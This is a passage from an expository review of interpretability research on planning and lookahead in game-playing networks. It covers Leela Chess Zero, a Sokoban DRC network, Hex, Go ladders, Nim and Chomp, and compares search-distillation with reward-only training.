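To find out what changes, Sandmann and colleagues measured each layer's preferences with the hand-written evaluation terms of an old version of Stockfish. Late layers increasingly favored moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. The researchers then used positions from ordinary games, not puzzles, to calculate a direction in the network's internal numbers that weakens its preference for reducing the opponent's threats. Adding this direction at every square just before the last layer recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

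With the same steering on a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 more and failed 129 that it had solved before. Random directions helped much less. Another possible explanation is that the steering simply favors forcing moves, since 98.3% of the forgotten solutions begin with a capture, a check or a sacrifice. Sandmann and colleagues compared the terms and found that three of the four related to safety worked better than their connection with such moves would predict. Caution is therefore a plausible main cause, although they haven't identified how the network implements it. Puzzles reward aggression, so a network steered this way could well play worse in ordinary games.

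### A correct target and a wrong answer

The distillation target doesn't explain these failures, because the training search would put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the solutions if these positions came up in training. The table compares the policy just before the last layer with the final output. Cross-entropy is the distillation loss, so lower is better.

| | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
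|---|---|---|
| Number of puzzles | 8,648 | 23,601 |
| Right move on top before the last layer | 43.7% | 76.7% |
| Right move on top in the final output | 0% | 100% |
| Cross-entropy before the last layer | 1.72 | 1.03 |
| Cross-entropy of the final output | 2.22 | 0.52 |

On average, the last layer raises the loss by about 0.5 on a forgotten puzzle and lowers it by about as much on a solved one. Solved puzzles are almost three times as common, so the last layer reduces the total loss even on this collection of hard tactics. The benefit is probably greater in ordinary positions, where a quiet move is more often correct.

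Gradient descent follows the average loss, so it can strengthen a habit that overrides some correct lookahead, as long as the habit helps more often in other positions. A network that overrode lookahead only when the lookahead was wrong would have a lower loss, but training didn't produce one. So even if search distillation provides the right answer and the network learns enough lookahead to find it, the final output may not use that lookahead when it should.

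Playing strength can understate how much lookahead a network has learned. Counting only the puzzles that the network answers correctly would have missed the lookahead in thousands of others. Comparing two training methods by strength could mislead in the same way, for example if one network had learned more lookahead but also a stronger tendency to override it.

Sandmann and colleagues point out that a model trained by reward on its own attempts doesn't get the correction that Leela's search provides. A reward-only learner with Leela's policy would try the solution to a typical forgotten puzzle only about once in six attempts, whereas the search almost always finds it.

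### The missing comparison

None of these experiments varied the training signal. The evidence for lookahead comes from one finished network. Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in other Leela networks, but they didn't compare those networks with one of the same design trained on reward alone. The lookahead may come from search distillation, but it could also come from the network's design, the amount of training or the game itself.

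The input for each square includes a code for all the squares that some piece could reach from it in one move, so the network doesn't have to discover the geometry of chess moves. This may make it easier to learn heads that follow knight or rook moves. Jenner and colleagues also warn that chess may favor lookahead unusually strongly.

The network was trained on game results as well as search results. The game results trained its value output, whose gradients passed through the same layers as the policy's, so some of the lookahead could have developed because it helped predict who would win. This particular network also learned from records of searches guided by an earlier network, so the difficulty of its targets didn't depend on its own progress. It is therefore not a clean test of the idea that a network learns lookahead in stages as its own searches improve.

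Networks that learned chess from Stockfish's evaluations or from human moves would be a closer comparison than DRC, since they play the same game as Leela. To isolate the effect of distillation, researchers would need to train a second network, with Leela's layers and inputs, only on the results of its own games, then repeat the patching, cutting and probing experiments on both.

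## Planning found inside the reward-trained Sokoban network

DRC was not trained on search results, so any planning inside it must come from training on reward. Bush and colleagues count a network as planning if it forms plans (sequences of possible future actions), evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. A network that forms plans and acts on them is looking ahead, and one that also evaluates them comes closer to internal search.

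### A plan stored square by square

Because DRC's memory is shaped like the board and Sokoban's rules are local, Bush and colleagues guessed that the network's memory for each square would store what it plans to happen there. They defined two facts about every square: the direction in which the player will next step onto it, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Each can be up, down, left, right or never. The correct values depend on how the network goes on to play, so they let it finish each level before labeling the squares.

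They then trained probes to read these facts from the memory of a DRC(3,3). The smallest probe's input is only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for one square. As a control, they trained the same kind of probe on the board itself. They measured F1 instead of accuracy because the correct answer for most squares is "never", so a probe that always gave that answer would have high accuracy. For "up", for example, F1 combines the share of the probe's "up" answers that are correct with the share of true "up" squares that it finds. The table gives the average F1 over the five values, using the network's second layer.

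| Fact | Probe sees | From the memory | From the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box pushes | one square | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| Box pushes | 3×3 squares | 0.95 | 0.52 |
| Player's steps | one square | 0.86 | 0.23 |
| Player's steps | 3×3 squares | 0.89 | 0.46 |

A probe that reads only one square can't compute a route across the board, so the network must already have computed it. Adding the eight neighboring squares barely improves the probe's accuracy when it reads the network's memory, which means that the memory at each square stores that square's part of the plan.

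DRC's plan is more like a map with arrows on it than a list of moves in order. Bush and colleagues tested for such a list with probes that read a whole layer's memory and predicted the move one to ten steps ahead. Although these probes had 64 times as many weights, they did only somewhat better than controls that saw the board.

### Redrawing the arrows

To check that the network uses this information, the researchers changed it and watched what the network did. For each value k, the one-square probe has a vector w_k of 32 weights. Adding it to the memory g at a square makes the probe more likely to read k there:

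g(x,y) ← g(x,y) + w_k

Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the player has a short and a long route to the boxes, and 200 in which a box has a short and a long route to a target. The network normally takes the short route. The researchers added the "never" vector along the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful only if the network then solved the level by the long route. The controls used random vectors of similar magnitude.

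| Change | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route, probe vectors | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's route, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe vectors | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Results varied widely between random vectors, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain in some cells. The gap is clearest for boxes in the third layer.

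These levels are simple, but in a 2024 study Taufeeque and colleagues ran a similar test on hard levels with their own DRC. They tried to change a box's next push to each of the three other directions, and at least one of these changes worked in 82.5% of cases. The average success rate over all directions was 49.3%, apparently because the network rarely made a push that would trap the box, even when its plan was altered. Changing the player's planned direction worked in at most 20.7% of cases. The box routes seem to be the most important part of the plan in hard levels.

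### Routes that grow from both ends

Bush and colleagues also read out the plan after each pass. The routes grow forward from boxes and backward from targets until the two parts meet, and several can grow in the same pass because a convolution acts on the whole board at once. The researchers compare this to a parallel bidirectional search. MCTS searches only forward from the current position. Sokoban suits a bidirectional search unusually well because the boxes and targets are obvious places to start.

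The routes also change as they grow. In one level, the plan first sent two boxes to the same target, the only one the upper box could reach. Two passes later, it sent the lower box to a different target. When the researchers blocked a planned route with a new wall partway through a level, the network found a way around it. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the network switched to it in three of five examples and kept the old route in the other two. It also formed box routes in levels without a player. These are individual examples on hand-built levels, so they show what the network can do but not how often it does it.

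A larger experiment used corridors with the same trap as the two-room level, with a target at the entrance and a second box at the far end. It included 80 levels for each of four corridor lengths. When the corridor was 2 squares long, the network solved at least half the levels without extra computation before its first move. When it was 14 squares long, the network needed three extra steps of computation to do as well. In the examples with long corridors, the plan at first included the fatal push. Meanwhile, the player's planned path to the far box grew backward through the corridor, and once it reached the entrance, the push disappeared from the plan.

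An intervention supports this explanation. On the 200 levels that DRC fails without extra time, Bush and colleagues added the missing arrow, the vector for the player stepping onto the entrance square. The network could then solve levels without the extra time. The intervention worked well in the second layer, so they infer that the network detects such conflicts in that layer or between it and the third.

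Extra time helps on ordinary levels too. Taufeeque and colleagues showed their network the starting position several times before letting it move. With six of these extra steps, the share of medium levels it solved rose from 76.6% to 81.3%. It solved 6.87% of the levels only with the extra steps and 2.23% only without them. Levels with longer solutions gained more. On the levels where waiting helped, the network without the wait had pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early. The box routes in its memory also became longer and more accurate during the wait, so the extra steps were improving the plan.

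The network sometimes gains this time on its own by walking the player in a circle back to the same position, even though it loses 0.1 points with every step. During these cycles, the plan changes about 60% faster than at other times. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced each of 13,702 cycles with as many waiting steps as the cycle had taken, and in 86.7% of cases no new cycle began immediately afterward. Many of the cycles therefore seem to serve as thinking time.

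### The channels that hold the plan

*Interpreting learned search* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025; revised as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*) traces how the same network builds its routes. Each of the three layers stores 32 numbers for every square, and a channel is one of those numbers taken across the whole board. The researchers inspected all 96 channels.

| What the channels hold | Number |
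|---|---|
| Box routes, one direction per channel | 20 |
| Player routes, one direction per channel | 10 |
| Routes in several directions combined | 29 |
| The next move | 8 |
| Positions of targets, boxes or the player | 8 |
| No label | 21 |

The first three groups are the path channels. A box-right channel, for example, is active on squares from which the player will push a box to the right. Some path channels cover roughly the next 10 moves, and long-term ones cover moves 10 to 50 steps ahead. If two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the second push until the player has made the first. The path channels therefore hold some information about when pushes will happen, as well as where and in which direction.

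Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether the path channels carry the plan from one move to the next. They erased what had built up in these channels by replacing it with what the network would compute from the previous position alone, starting with an empty memory. The share of medium levels solved fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when they did the same to the 37 other channels, and by 41.3% when they did it to 37 randomly chosen path channels.

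### One box, two routes

A small level shows how the network builds a plan and settles on it. The target is below and to the right of the box. The player can push the box down and then right, or right and then down, and both routes are equally good.

The encoder starts the plan by activating squares a short way ahead of the box and squares from which a push would lead toward the target. By the second pass, the path channels show both routes, and the box's own square is about equally active in the box-down and box-right channels.

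Convolution kernels, the small grids of weights applied around every square, then extend the routes. In the box-right channels, one kernel spreads activity to the next square on the right, which lengthens a route forward from the box, and another spreads it to the left, which lengthens a route backward from the target. Turn kernels pass activity from one direction's channels to another's, so a route can switch from moving down to moving right. These kernels are weaker than the straight ones, so routes tend to turn only where they can't continue straight. Walls and targets contribute negative values that stop a route from running past them.

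The two routes also compete. On each square, the short-term channels for one direction strengthen themselves and weaken the channels for the others. Box-down strengthens itself slightly more than box-right, which breaks the tie. On the sixth pass, box-down wins on the box's square, and the route that starts to the right fades. The network chooses a move after every third pass, so it makes its first move before it has settled on a route.

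When Taufeeque and colleagues set the connections between box-down and box-right to zero, both routes stayed active. Competition through these connections therefore normally removes the second route.

To act on the plan, the network copies the box's route into the player channels and adds a path from the player to the box. Another group of channels picks out the arrow on the player's square, which becomes the next move. After the player moves, the new picture of the board cancels the arrow the player just followed.

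### How a blocked route loses

The network needs only a tiebreak to choose between equal routes, but when one route is a dead end, it has to use information from farther along that route. Taufeeque and colleagues traced an example in a 20-by-20 level, where a route growing backward from the target reached a junction. The route first continued straight, because the kernels that extend routes straight ahead are stronger, then turned and ran into a wall.

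The wall produced a negative value in the path channel. The kernels that extend routes spread negative values as well as positive ones, so this value traveled back toward the junction and weakened the blocked route. The other branch could then grow, and it connected with the route from the box.

The researchers repeated the run but made the value at the wall positive. The network kept the blocked route and planned to push the box through the wall. They also tested the mechanism on cases, drawn from 512 levels, where part of a plan had faded next to a negative value. Making that value positive prevented the fading in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones. A lower figure is expected for the short-term channels because they also become negative when another direction wins.

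The longer of two routes sometimes wins, even though the training reward penalizes every step. In another level, the researchers started the network with two unfinished routes in its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When both were two squares short of the target, the longer one won because it arrived with higher activity. When the longer one had three squares to go and the shorter one two, the shorter one won. The route that connects first, or most strongly, seems to win. This usually favors short routes, since routes grow one square at a time, but the path channels don't store a route's length.

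### How much of the network this explains

Taufeeque and colleagues call their account partial. They labeled 75 of the 96 channels, but the labels capture only some of what the channels do. Predictions based on the current board and the network's future moves had an average correlation of 66% with activity in box channels and 51% with activity in player channels. The researchers treat these figures as lower bounds because their method was simple and couldn't represent, for example, a route the network had considered and dropped.

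Some of the 21 unlabeled channels matter on harder levels. The researchers also can't explain how the network decides when to leave one box and work on another, why moving the player by one square sometimes changes the chosen route, or why routes tend to grow toward boxes and targets within 10 to 15 squares.

The account predicts how the network fails and how to repair it. In very large levels, activity fades along a route before the two ends can meet. The unmodified network solved the junction level at 20 by 20 squares but failed at 30 by 30 and 40 by 40. Multiplying the kernels that maintain its memory by 1.2 let it solve the level up to 40 by 40. Four more DRCs, trained from different random starting weights, developed similar channels and extension kernels, and most also developed the same competition between directions.

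These findings apply to one network design in one game. Bush and colleagues found preliminary signs of similar plans in a ResNet, which has no memory, but nobody has traced its mechanism in the same detail.

### Lookahead or search

DRC clearly looks ahead, because it represents future pushes and changing those representations changes its actions. Pattern matching is also a less plausible explanation for DRC than for Leela, because the same extension kernels work on much larger boards than DRC saw in training.

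In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded with low confidence that the DRC network doesn't search. They had seen it replace one plan with another, but had found neither two plans at the same time nor any mechanism for comparing them, and a probe for the value of each plan had failed. The 2025 analysis found much of this missing evidence. In the small level, two routes exist at once and the stronger one suppresses the other, while the junction level shows that a route's strength can depend on an obstacle farther along it. This competition happens inside DRC before it produces any move probabilities, whereas Leela's candidate moves may compete only because their probabilities must add up to one.

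This meets the definition of internal search, but only for single routes. Taufeeque and colleagues note that DRC handles each box separately and lacks the unified representation of a future position that an ordinary search program would have. The corridor experiments show that DRC can drop a fatal push once it conflicts with another part of the plan. They don't show that DRC compares two complete solutions, which a search of the two-room level would do.

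Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call DRC a mesa-optimizer, a learned optimizer of the kind Hubinger and colleagues described. They treat the activity of the path channels as its value function because it determines which route the network takes. This is a better case for mesa-optimization than anyone has made for Leela. But the experiment with the longer route suggests that the activity mostly reflects how soon and how strongly a route connects. It doesn't rank whole outcomes, so calling it an explicitly represented objective seems generous.

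### What the reward route needed

DRC shows that gradient descent can produce planning without training targets from a search. In the network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied, the competition between directions had formed after 19 million of the two billion training moves. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their network after every million moves for the first 50 million. The copies with more readable plans gained more from extra thinking time, which suggests that the extra time improves the stored plans.

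It is less clear how much DRC's design contributed. The network reuses its kernels on every square and every pass, so gradient descent only has to find a kernel that extends a route by one square. The network can then repeat that step until the route is complete. Leela's layers each have their own weights, so a chess network may have to learn a similar step several times.

The 2024 study gives some idea of what the design is worth in playing strength. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a ResNet on reward in the same way. It solved 59.4% of medium levels after two billion moves, while DRC had already reached 66.6% after 500 million. The ResNet was also the larger network, with 3.07 million weights to DRC's 1.29 million. (Guez and colleagues had published a much bigger difference in size, but some of their counts were typographical errors.)

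On these levels, DRC's design was therefore equivalent to more than a fourfold increase in training data. The comparison doesn't show whether a less suitable network would ever plan as well as DRC, or how much data it would need. It is also unknown whether a DRC trained on search results would have learned to form plans in fewer than 19 million moves.

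## Which discoveries of the search reach the network

Leela's last layers can override a solution that its inner layers have already found, so even a correct search target doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Training can also go wrong earlier, since the search may miss the good move, the targets may be too noisy, or the network may fail to learn the rule behind them. These failures are hard to tell apart in chess, where nobody knows the best move in most positions. Hex, Go and Nim have situations with a known right answer, which researchers have used to compare what a search finds with what its network learns.

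### Bridges and dead cells in Hex

In Hex, the connection game that Anthony and colleagues used, players take turns filling cells. Two pieces of the same color form a bridge if they both touch the same two empty cells. If the opponent fills one, the player can fill the other to connect the pieces.

In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) studied nine patterns of this kind in an AlphaZero-style program for a nine-by-nine board, using copies saved at 21 points in its training. For most patterns, they built boards on which the program would lose unless it used the pattern correctly. In the bridge test, White plays into one of the two cells and Black must immediately take the other. They gave each test to the search and to the network's policy output alone. They also trained probes to detect the patterns in the network's layers, and compared them with probes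 trained on boards with their cells scrambled.

The search began passing the tests before the policy output did, and play on the tests improved before the probe results did. By the end of training, the program could use all the helpful patterns to win. Lovering and colleagues conclude that the search found the patterns first and the network then learned them, as expected under distillation.

The order is only weak evidence that the network learned the pattern from the search, though. The search has the network's outputs plus some lookahead, so it should pass a short forced test before the network does, even if the network learns the pattern some other way, such as from game results. Lovering and colleagues also didn't test whether the information their probes found affects the program's moves.

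In Hex, the correct move's score rose relative to other moves before the move became the top choice, as one would expect if partial knowledge already lowers the loss. But patterns of different complexity appeared at about the same time, and the network learned which cells are neighbors no earlier than it learned the patterns. These results therefore give little support to the idea that a network learns the simple parts of a computation first, although 21 copies of the network may be too few to show a quick succession of stages.

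The network mostly failed to learn to avoid dead cells. A dead cell can't affect the result, whoever fills it, so playing there wastes a move. The trained program still wasted moves in about a quarter of the tests of this pattern. In one position, Black could win at once, but the search usually chose a move that won a turn later. The program gets no extra reward for winning quickly, so nothing in the reward favors either move. Training targets taken from the search can't teach the network to avoid dead cells if the search doesn't avoid them.

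### Go with and without search

AlphaGo Zero gives a rough idea of how much of a search's strength a network can absorb. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports a rating of 5,185 Elo for the full program and 3,055 for its network alone. By the standard Elo formula, the network would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. But with a single pass and no search, it was almost as strong as AlphaGo Fan (3,144), the older version that combined networks with search to beat the European champion in 2015.

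In the games that produced the 2,130-point gap, the full program had five seconds per move, whereas a training search of 1,600 simulations took about 0.4 seconds in an earlier run. The network was probably competing against a much deeper search than the one it had learned to copy, so the gap doesn't measure how much distillation failed to transfer. A better network also improves the search, so the gap may not close even if the network keeps learning.

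Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *ELF OpenGo*, describe an open reimplementation of AlphaZero for Go that won all 20 of its games against top professionals. At the end of training, doubling the number of simulations still added about 200 Elo points. They also found that the network learned good middle-game and endgame moves at nearly the same rate. If it had learned from the end of the game backward, the middle-game moves would have lagged. But a middle-game position can contain a short tactic, so the network may still have learned short forced lines before long ones.

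### Why ladders took so long

A ladder is a forced sequence in Go. The attacker threatens to capture some stones, the defender extends them by one stone, and the attacker threatens them again. The stones zigzag diagonally until they reach the edge, where the attacker captures them all. If another of the defender's stones, called a ladder breaker, already lies on the path, the group can connect to it and escape.

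Ladders are among the first things human Go players learn, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in training. Tian and colleagues' program also learned ladder moves slowly and never fully mastered them, even after about 20 million games.

Neither team isolated the cause, but the search was probably the first obstacle. A Go position can have 300 or more legal moves. With an untrained network, 1,600 simulations are enough to try each move about five times, far too few to follow a ladder for dozens of moves. If the search stops before the breaker, it cannot determine whether the ladder works. It can follow the line to the end only once the network gives each forced move a high probability.

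Haoxing Du studied what a trained network does with ladders in *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (2023). The network belongs to Leela Zero, an open-source copy of AlphaGo Zero and a different program from Leela Chess Zero. Du made 50 pairs of boards that differed only in whether they had a breaker. Without search, the network gave the attacker's next ladder move an average probability of 39.7% when there was no breaker and 3.4% when there was one. (These are averages of log probabilities, converted back.)

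Most of this judgment passes through one of the network's 256 channels in the first five of its 40 layers. Du copied this channel's values from the boards with a breaker into the network's pass on the boards without one. This produced 79.9% of the full difference in log probability, which is enough to lower a probability of 39.7% to about 5.6%. Copying the next most important channel produced only 15.7%.

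The speed of the computation suggests that the network doesn't play out the ladder one move at a time. Information can travel at most two points across the board per layer, so in Du's example the breaker can't affect the ladder move in fewer than four layers. The channel already distinguishes the two boards by then. When Du moved a stone to remove the ladder, the channel hardly changed, although the network's choice of move did. The network seems to check for a stone along the diagonal whether or not there is a ladder, and use the result later if needed. If so, the network learned the search's conclusion without learning the line of play behind it.

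This shortcut has limits. Du used only two starting lengths because the network judged shorter and longer ladders much less accurately. Du thinks this is because players almost never play ladders out, so long ones are rare in the training games. The search may still read long ladders correctly, but only positions that occur in games become training examples, and positions deep in the search tree usually don't occur. A program that is good at reading ladders may therefore produce few examples of long ones.

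In a comment on the post, an expert Go player mentioned positions where Leela Zero fails to detect that a large group is one move from capture. The commenter took this as a sign that the network has many overlapping heuristics instead of a general method for counting a group's remaining free points.

### Why Nim depends on parity

Nim is much simpler than Go. Players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

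A winning move in Nim leaves an even number of ones in every column when the heap sizes are written in binary. Heaps of 1, 3 and 5 are 001, 011 and 101, so every column has an odd number of ones. Taking three counters from the largest heap leaves 001, 011 and 010, which makes every column even.

The player who faces all-even columns loses against correct play. Any move changes one heap and so makes at least one column odd, and the opponent can always make them all even again. The nim-sum has a 1 for each odd column and a 0 for each even one, so computing each digit is a parity problem like the one in Tsilivis and colleagues' theorem.

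Zhou and Riis (2022) point out in *Impartial Games* that part of a Nim position may give no information about who is winning, whereas part of a chess or Go position usually gives some.

### Where AlphaZero's method fails in Nim

Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program to play Nim with five, six and seven heaps of 1, 3, 5 and so on, using 50, 60 and 100 simulations per move respectively. With five heaps, its policy network picked winning moves much more often than chance. With seven, it was hardly better than random, and the value network was right only about half the time. The seven-heap board has 645,120 possible positions, far fewer than chess.

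The program's rating against its own earlier versions still rose on all three boards, though it leveled off on the largest. The program was learning to beat those versions without learning how to win from most positions.

Three positions show how the search can fail:

- With heaps of 1, 3, 3, 5, 4 and 10, the network favored losing moves, but not overwhelmingly. The winning move got three visits out of 64, which is close to the number of simulations in training. It got more than half of the visits after 65,536 simulations and 99.1% after four million. A longer search would have given the network a good target.
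- With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the network gave a losing move a probability of 97.4%. The only winning move had received about nine visits after more than four million simulations.
- At the start of the seven-heap game, the network rated all moves about equally. After more than four million simulations, two of the winning moves had 1.15% and 0.65% of the visits, less than the 2% they would get from an equal split among all 49 moves.

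The value targets are also unreliable because they come from the results of games between weak players, so a winning position is often labeled a loss. Zhou and Riis cite their own *Exploring Parity Challenges in Reinforcement Learning through Curriculum Learning with Noisy Labels* (2023), in which models trained on parity with a modest share of wrong labels could only guess on moderately long inputs. Wrong value estimates then make the policy targets worse too.

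To separate the causes, Zhou and Riis replaced the networks with lookup tables on the five-heap board and kept the rest of the training the same. A table stores each position separately, so it doesn't have to learn a general rule. The table-based policy reached about 80% accuracy, roughly twice that of the policy network. The search was therefore producing mostly useful targets on the small board, but the network was failing to learn from them.

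The value network was much more accurate, at about 90%, but a network that predicted a win for every position would also be right 90% of the time, because only 384 of the 3,840 five-heap positions are lost for the player to move. The accuracy therefore doesn't show that the value network had learned the nim-sum.

In a second control, each player could take counters only from certain heaps. The best strategy is then to take one counter at a time, and the player with more counters wins. The network learned this strategy within ten rounds of training on the same five-heap board with the same settings. In this game, a network that counts only some of the heaps will still often identify the player who is ahead.

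With seven heaps, the network can't guide the search to the winning moves, so the search can't produce the targets the network would need to improve.

### Correct labels are not always enough

Riis (2024), in *Mastering NIM and Impartial Games with Weak Neural Networks*, removed the search and the noise. The training set had about 800,000 Nim positions, each with 20 heaps of up to 15 counters, and the labels gave every winning move. A network that saw only the current position picked a winning move about 8% of the time, which is close to chance, and it didn't improve over 200 passes through the data.

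Another network also saw the position before the opponent's last move, and eventually chose correctly more than 99.99% of the time. The earlier positions all had a nim-sum of zero. If the opponent changes a heap from x to x′, the new nim-sum is therefore

x ⊕ x′

where ⊕ compares two binary numbers and writes a 1 wherever they differ. The network only has to compare the two sizes of one heap and then find a move that makes the same change. In the earlier example, suppose the opponent reduces the heap of 3 to 1. The difference between 011 and 001 is 010, so the reply is to remove the heap of 2, which leaves two equal heaps.

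Even this network spent many passes at about 54% accuracy. Riis attributes the delay to a shortcut. The last digit of the nim-sum was 1 in about 53.5% of the positions, so a network that had learned the rest of the rule could do fairly well by always treating that digit as 1. The network stopped relying on this shortcut only later.

Riis also proves that networks with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision can't play perfect Nim on boards of unlimited size if they see only the current position, even with the help of a polynomial-time search. This limit doesn't explain the experiment by itself. With 20 heaps, about 20 hidden units are enough to compute the parity of each column, so a network with two layers of 256 units was probably large enough. More likely, gradient descent couldn't find the rule because learning part of it gave almost no improvement.

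The two-position remedy depends on good play, because the change in one heap gives the new nim-sum only if the earlier nim-sum was zero. Riis found that it is still hard to get such a program to start learning from game results, even against a nearly perfect opponent.

### Better labels in Chomp and Connect Four

Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, tried both remedies on other games. In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square on a grid, which removes that square and everything below it and to its right. The player who takes the poisoned top-left square loses.

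AlphaZero's method succeeded on square boards, where the first player can win simply by taking the square diagonally next to the poisoned one and then mirroring the opponent's moves. On rectangular boards, which don't have this symmetry, the program's first move was wrong in every test game. The table gives the share of moves in complete games that agreed with a perfect solver, for the plain method and two variants. One variant also gave the network a few recent positions as input. The other added the solver's best moves as training labels and left the search unchanged.

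| Game | Plain method | Recent positions added | Solver labels added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chomp, 9×10 | 60.9% | 48.3% | 94.8% |
| Chomp, 10×11 | 47.4% | 46.3% | 100% |
| Connect Four | 78.5% | not tested | 84.9% |

Recent positions didn't help in Chomp, probably because one move can shorten many rows at once and there is no simple rule for undoing the change. Solver labels did help, so a network of the same kind could learn much better moves than it had learned from its search. The main problem in Chomp was therefore the training target. But the network may have learned certain lines of play from the labels more than a general rule. On the 10×11 board, it played complete games perfectly but was right in only 29 of 35 positions that Kong and colleagues reached by random moves.

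In Connect Four, solver labels delayed the program's first mistake from about the second move to about the sixth, but it never played a perfect game. It isn't clear whether the program needed more labels, a better network or a different design.

### What gets through

The table shows where the process failed in each case. The ladder entries are partly inferred, because nobody compared the search with the network at each stage of training.

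| Case | Search | Training target | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex bridges | found them early | useful | learned them |
| Hex dead cells | had no reason to avoid them | no clear preference | often wasted moves |
| Common Go ladders | probably found them late | useful once found | learned a shortcut |
| Unusually long or short ladders | may have read them | rare in training | judged them poorly |
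| Nim, five heaps | mostly useful | mostly useful | learned the policy poorly |
| Nim, seven heaps | missed winning moves | poor | near chance |
| Nim, perfect labels, one position | not needed | correct | near chance |
| Rectangular Chomp | often wrong | often wrong | much better with solver labels |

The length of a forced line matters mostly for the search. Whether the network can learn the result depends on whether a short computation gives the answer and whether part of that computation already helps. A ladder can run for dozens of moves, yet a network can evaluate it in a few layers by checking the diagonal. A random seven-heap Nim game lasts only about 16 moves, but the network never learned to evaluate the positions.

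A network can learn to read ladders in Go gradually. If it checks only the nearest few points on the diagonal, it will catch the nearest breakers, and it can then learn to check further. In Nim, checking six of seven heaps is often no better than checking none, because the answer depends on a parity computation over all of them. The learnable path-finding tasks differed from the others in the same way. Search distillation can supply the right answer in both games, but it doesn't make a partial parity computation useful.

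Chess is usually closer to ladders, because seeing a threat two moves ahead helps even a player who can't see four. But some chess positions resemble Nim. Zhou and Riis built one from pawns, in which players run out of safe moves, and tested an older Leela network on it. The network gave the winning move a probability of 20.7% and a losing move 50.4%. Its value output rated the winning move correctly, so the search fixed the error after visiting three positions. That search would have provided a good training target.

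In another position, from a game against Stockfish, Leela had a forced checkmate in five moves. Its policy gave the first move a probability of 16.5%, which is not especially low, but its search hadn't found the mate after more than a million positions. According to Zhou and Riis, the alpha-beta search of a conventional chess engine would find it almost instantly. A network trained to copy the result of Leela's search would not learn the mate from it, even if the network could represent the line well.

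## Experiments that hold other things fixed

In Nim and Chomp, training on search results sometimes gave poor play, but that doesn't show that the same networks would have done better if trained on reward alone. To find out, researchers have to train the same network both ways. Comparing Leela with DRC doesn't answer the question, because almost everything about them differs.

### What separates Leela from DRC

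| | Leela | DRC |
|---|---|---|
| Training signal for the policy | visit distributions from a search | reward |
| Layers | 15, each with its own weights | 3, run three times per move |
| Memory between moves | no | yes |
| Number of weights | 109 million | about 1.3 million |
| Game | an opponent who replies | a puzzle with no opponent |
| Reward | the result of the game | points for each box and for the level |
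| Tests for lookahead | patching and cutting connections on selected puzzles | reading and changing plans, extra thinking time |

Architecture alone can greatly change a network's strength. Monroe and colleagues compared two Leela networks of nearly equal size, a transformer with 191 million weights and an older convolutional network with 195 million. When each chose its moves in a single pass, the transformer rated 2374 Elo and the convolutional network 2096, a gap that gives the transformer an expected score of about 83%. Both learned from Leela's searches, though not necessarily from the same games.

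The games also require different kinds of lookahead. A Sokoban plan consists entirely of the player's own moves, so a network can form one by predicting its own behavior. In chess, an opponent with the opposite aim makes every second move in a line.

It is even hard to say which network had more data. The longest DRC run trained on two billion moves at three passes each, or six billion passes. A Leela-style loop with 800 simulations per position would use six billion passes on only 7.5 million positions. DRC therefore gets far more positions for the same number of passes, though each pass through Leela's network takes much more compute.

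Researchers also applied different tests to the two systems. Nobody can give Leela extra thinking time within one pass, and the patching experiments need a single best line of play, which most Sokoban levels don't have. The conclusion can depend on the test, since someone who had tried only Bush and colleagues' probes for an ordered list of moves might have concluded that DRC doesn't plan. As Bush and colleagues point out, those probes can't simply read the next moves off the plan, because it usually contains several paths and doesn't specify which one the player will follow first.

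DRC's long-term channels cover pushes up to 50 steps away, while the evidence of lookahead in Leela weakens around the seventh move. These distances aren't directly comparable, because a step in Sokoban moves the player by one square, and many steps in a row may involve no real choice.

### One Hex network, two training signals

Anthony and colleagues trained identical policy networks to play nine-by-nine Hex using two methods. The first, which they named Expert Iteration, repeatedly trains the network to copy a tree search and then uses the network to guide the next search. The second, REINFORCE, is the basic policy-gradient method, which makes the moves of a won game more probable and those of a lost game less probable. They left out value networks so that the architectures would match exactly, and ran each method five times.

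Expert Iteration learned stronger policies than training on reward alone, and learned them faster. It improved in every round and varied little from run to run. The researchers measured training time by the number of network evaluations. This count includes the positions that Expert Iteration's search evaluated with the network, but not the random playouts that the search also used.

Anthony and colleagues also varied how often the network learned from new searches. One version trained on three batches of 243,000 moves. Another added 24,300 moves at a time and trained on the most recent 243,000. The second version did substantially better, presumably because each improvement in the network reached the search sooner.

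"Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search" attributes the stability of Expert Iteration to how the search handles the opponent's replies. A network that learns from its results against one opponent can learn moves that work only because that opponent replies badly. A search tries several replies before it recommends a move, so its recommendations depend less on one opponent's mistakes.

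This is good evidence about strength, but both networks started from one that had already been trained to imitate a search of 10,000 simulations and played about as well as that search. If imitation had taught that network some lookahead, both networks started with it. The experiment therefore compares two ways of improving a search-trained network and can't show which signal produces lookahead from random weights. Starting from a trained network probably narrowed the gap in strength, since REINFORCE would otherwise have started from random play.

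The search also had access to the rules of Hex, so it could try a move, examine the consequences and take the move back, whereas REINFORCE learned only from games that the network played. Some of the advantage may come from this access rather than from the form of the training target.

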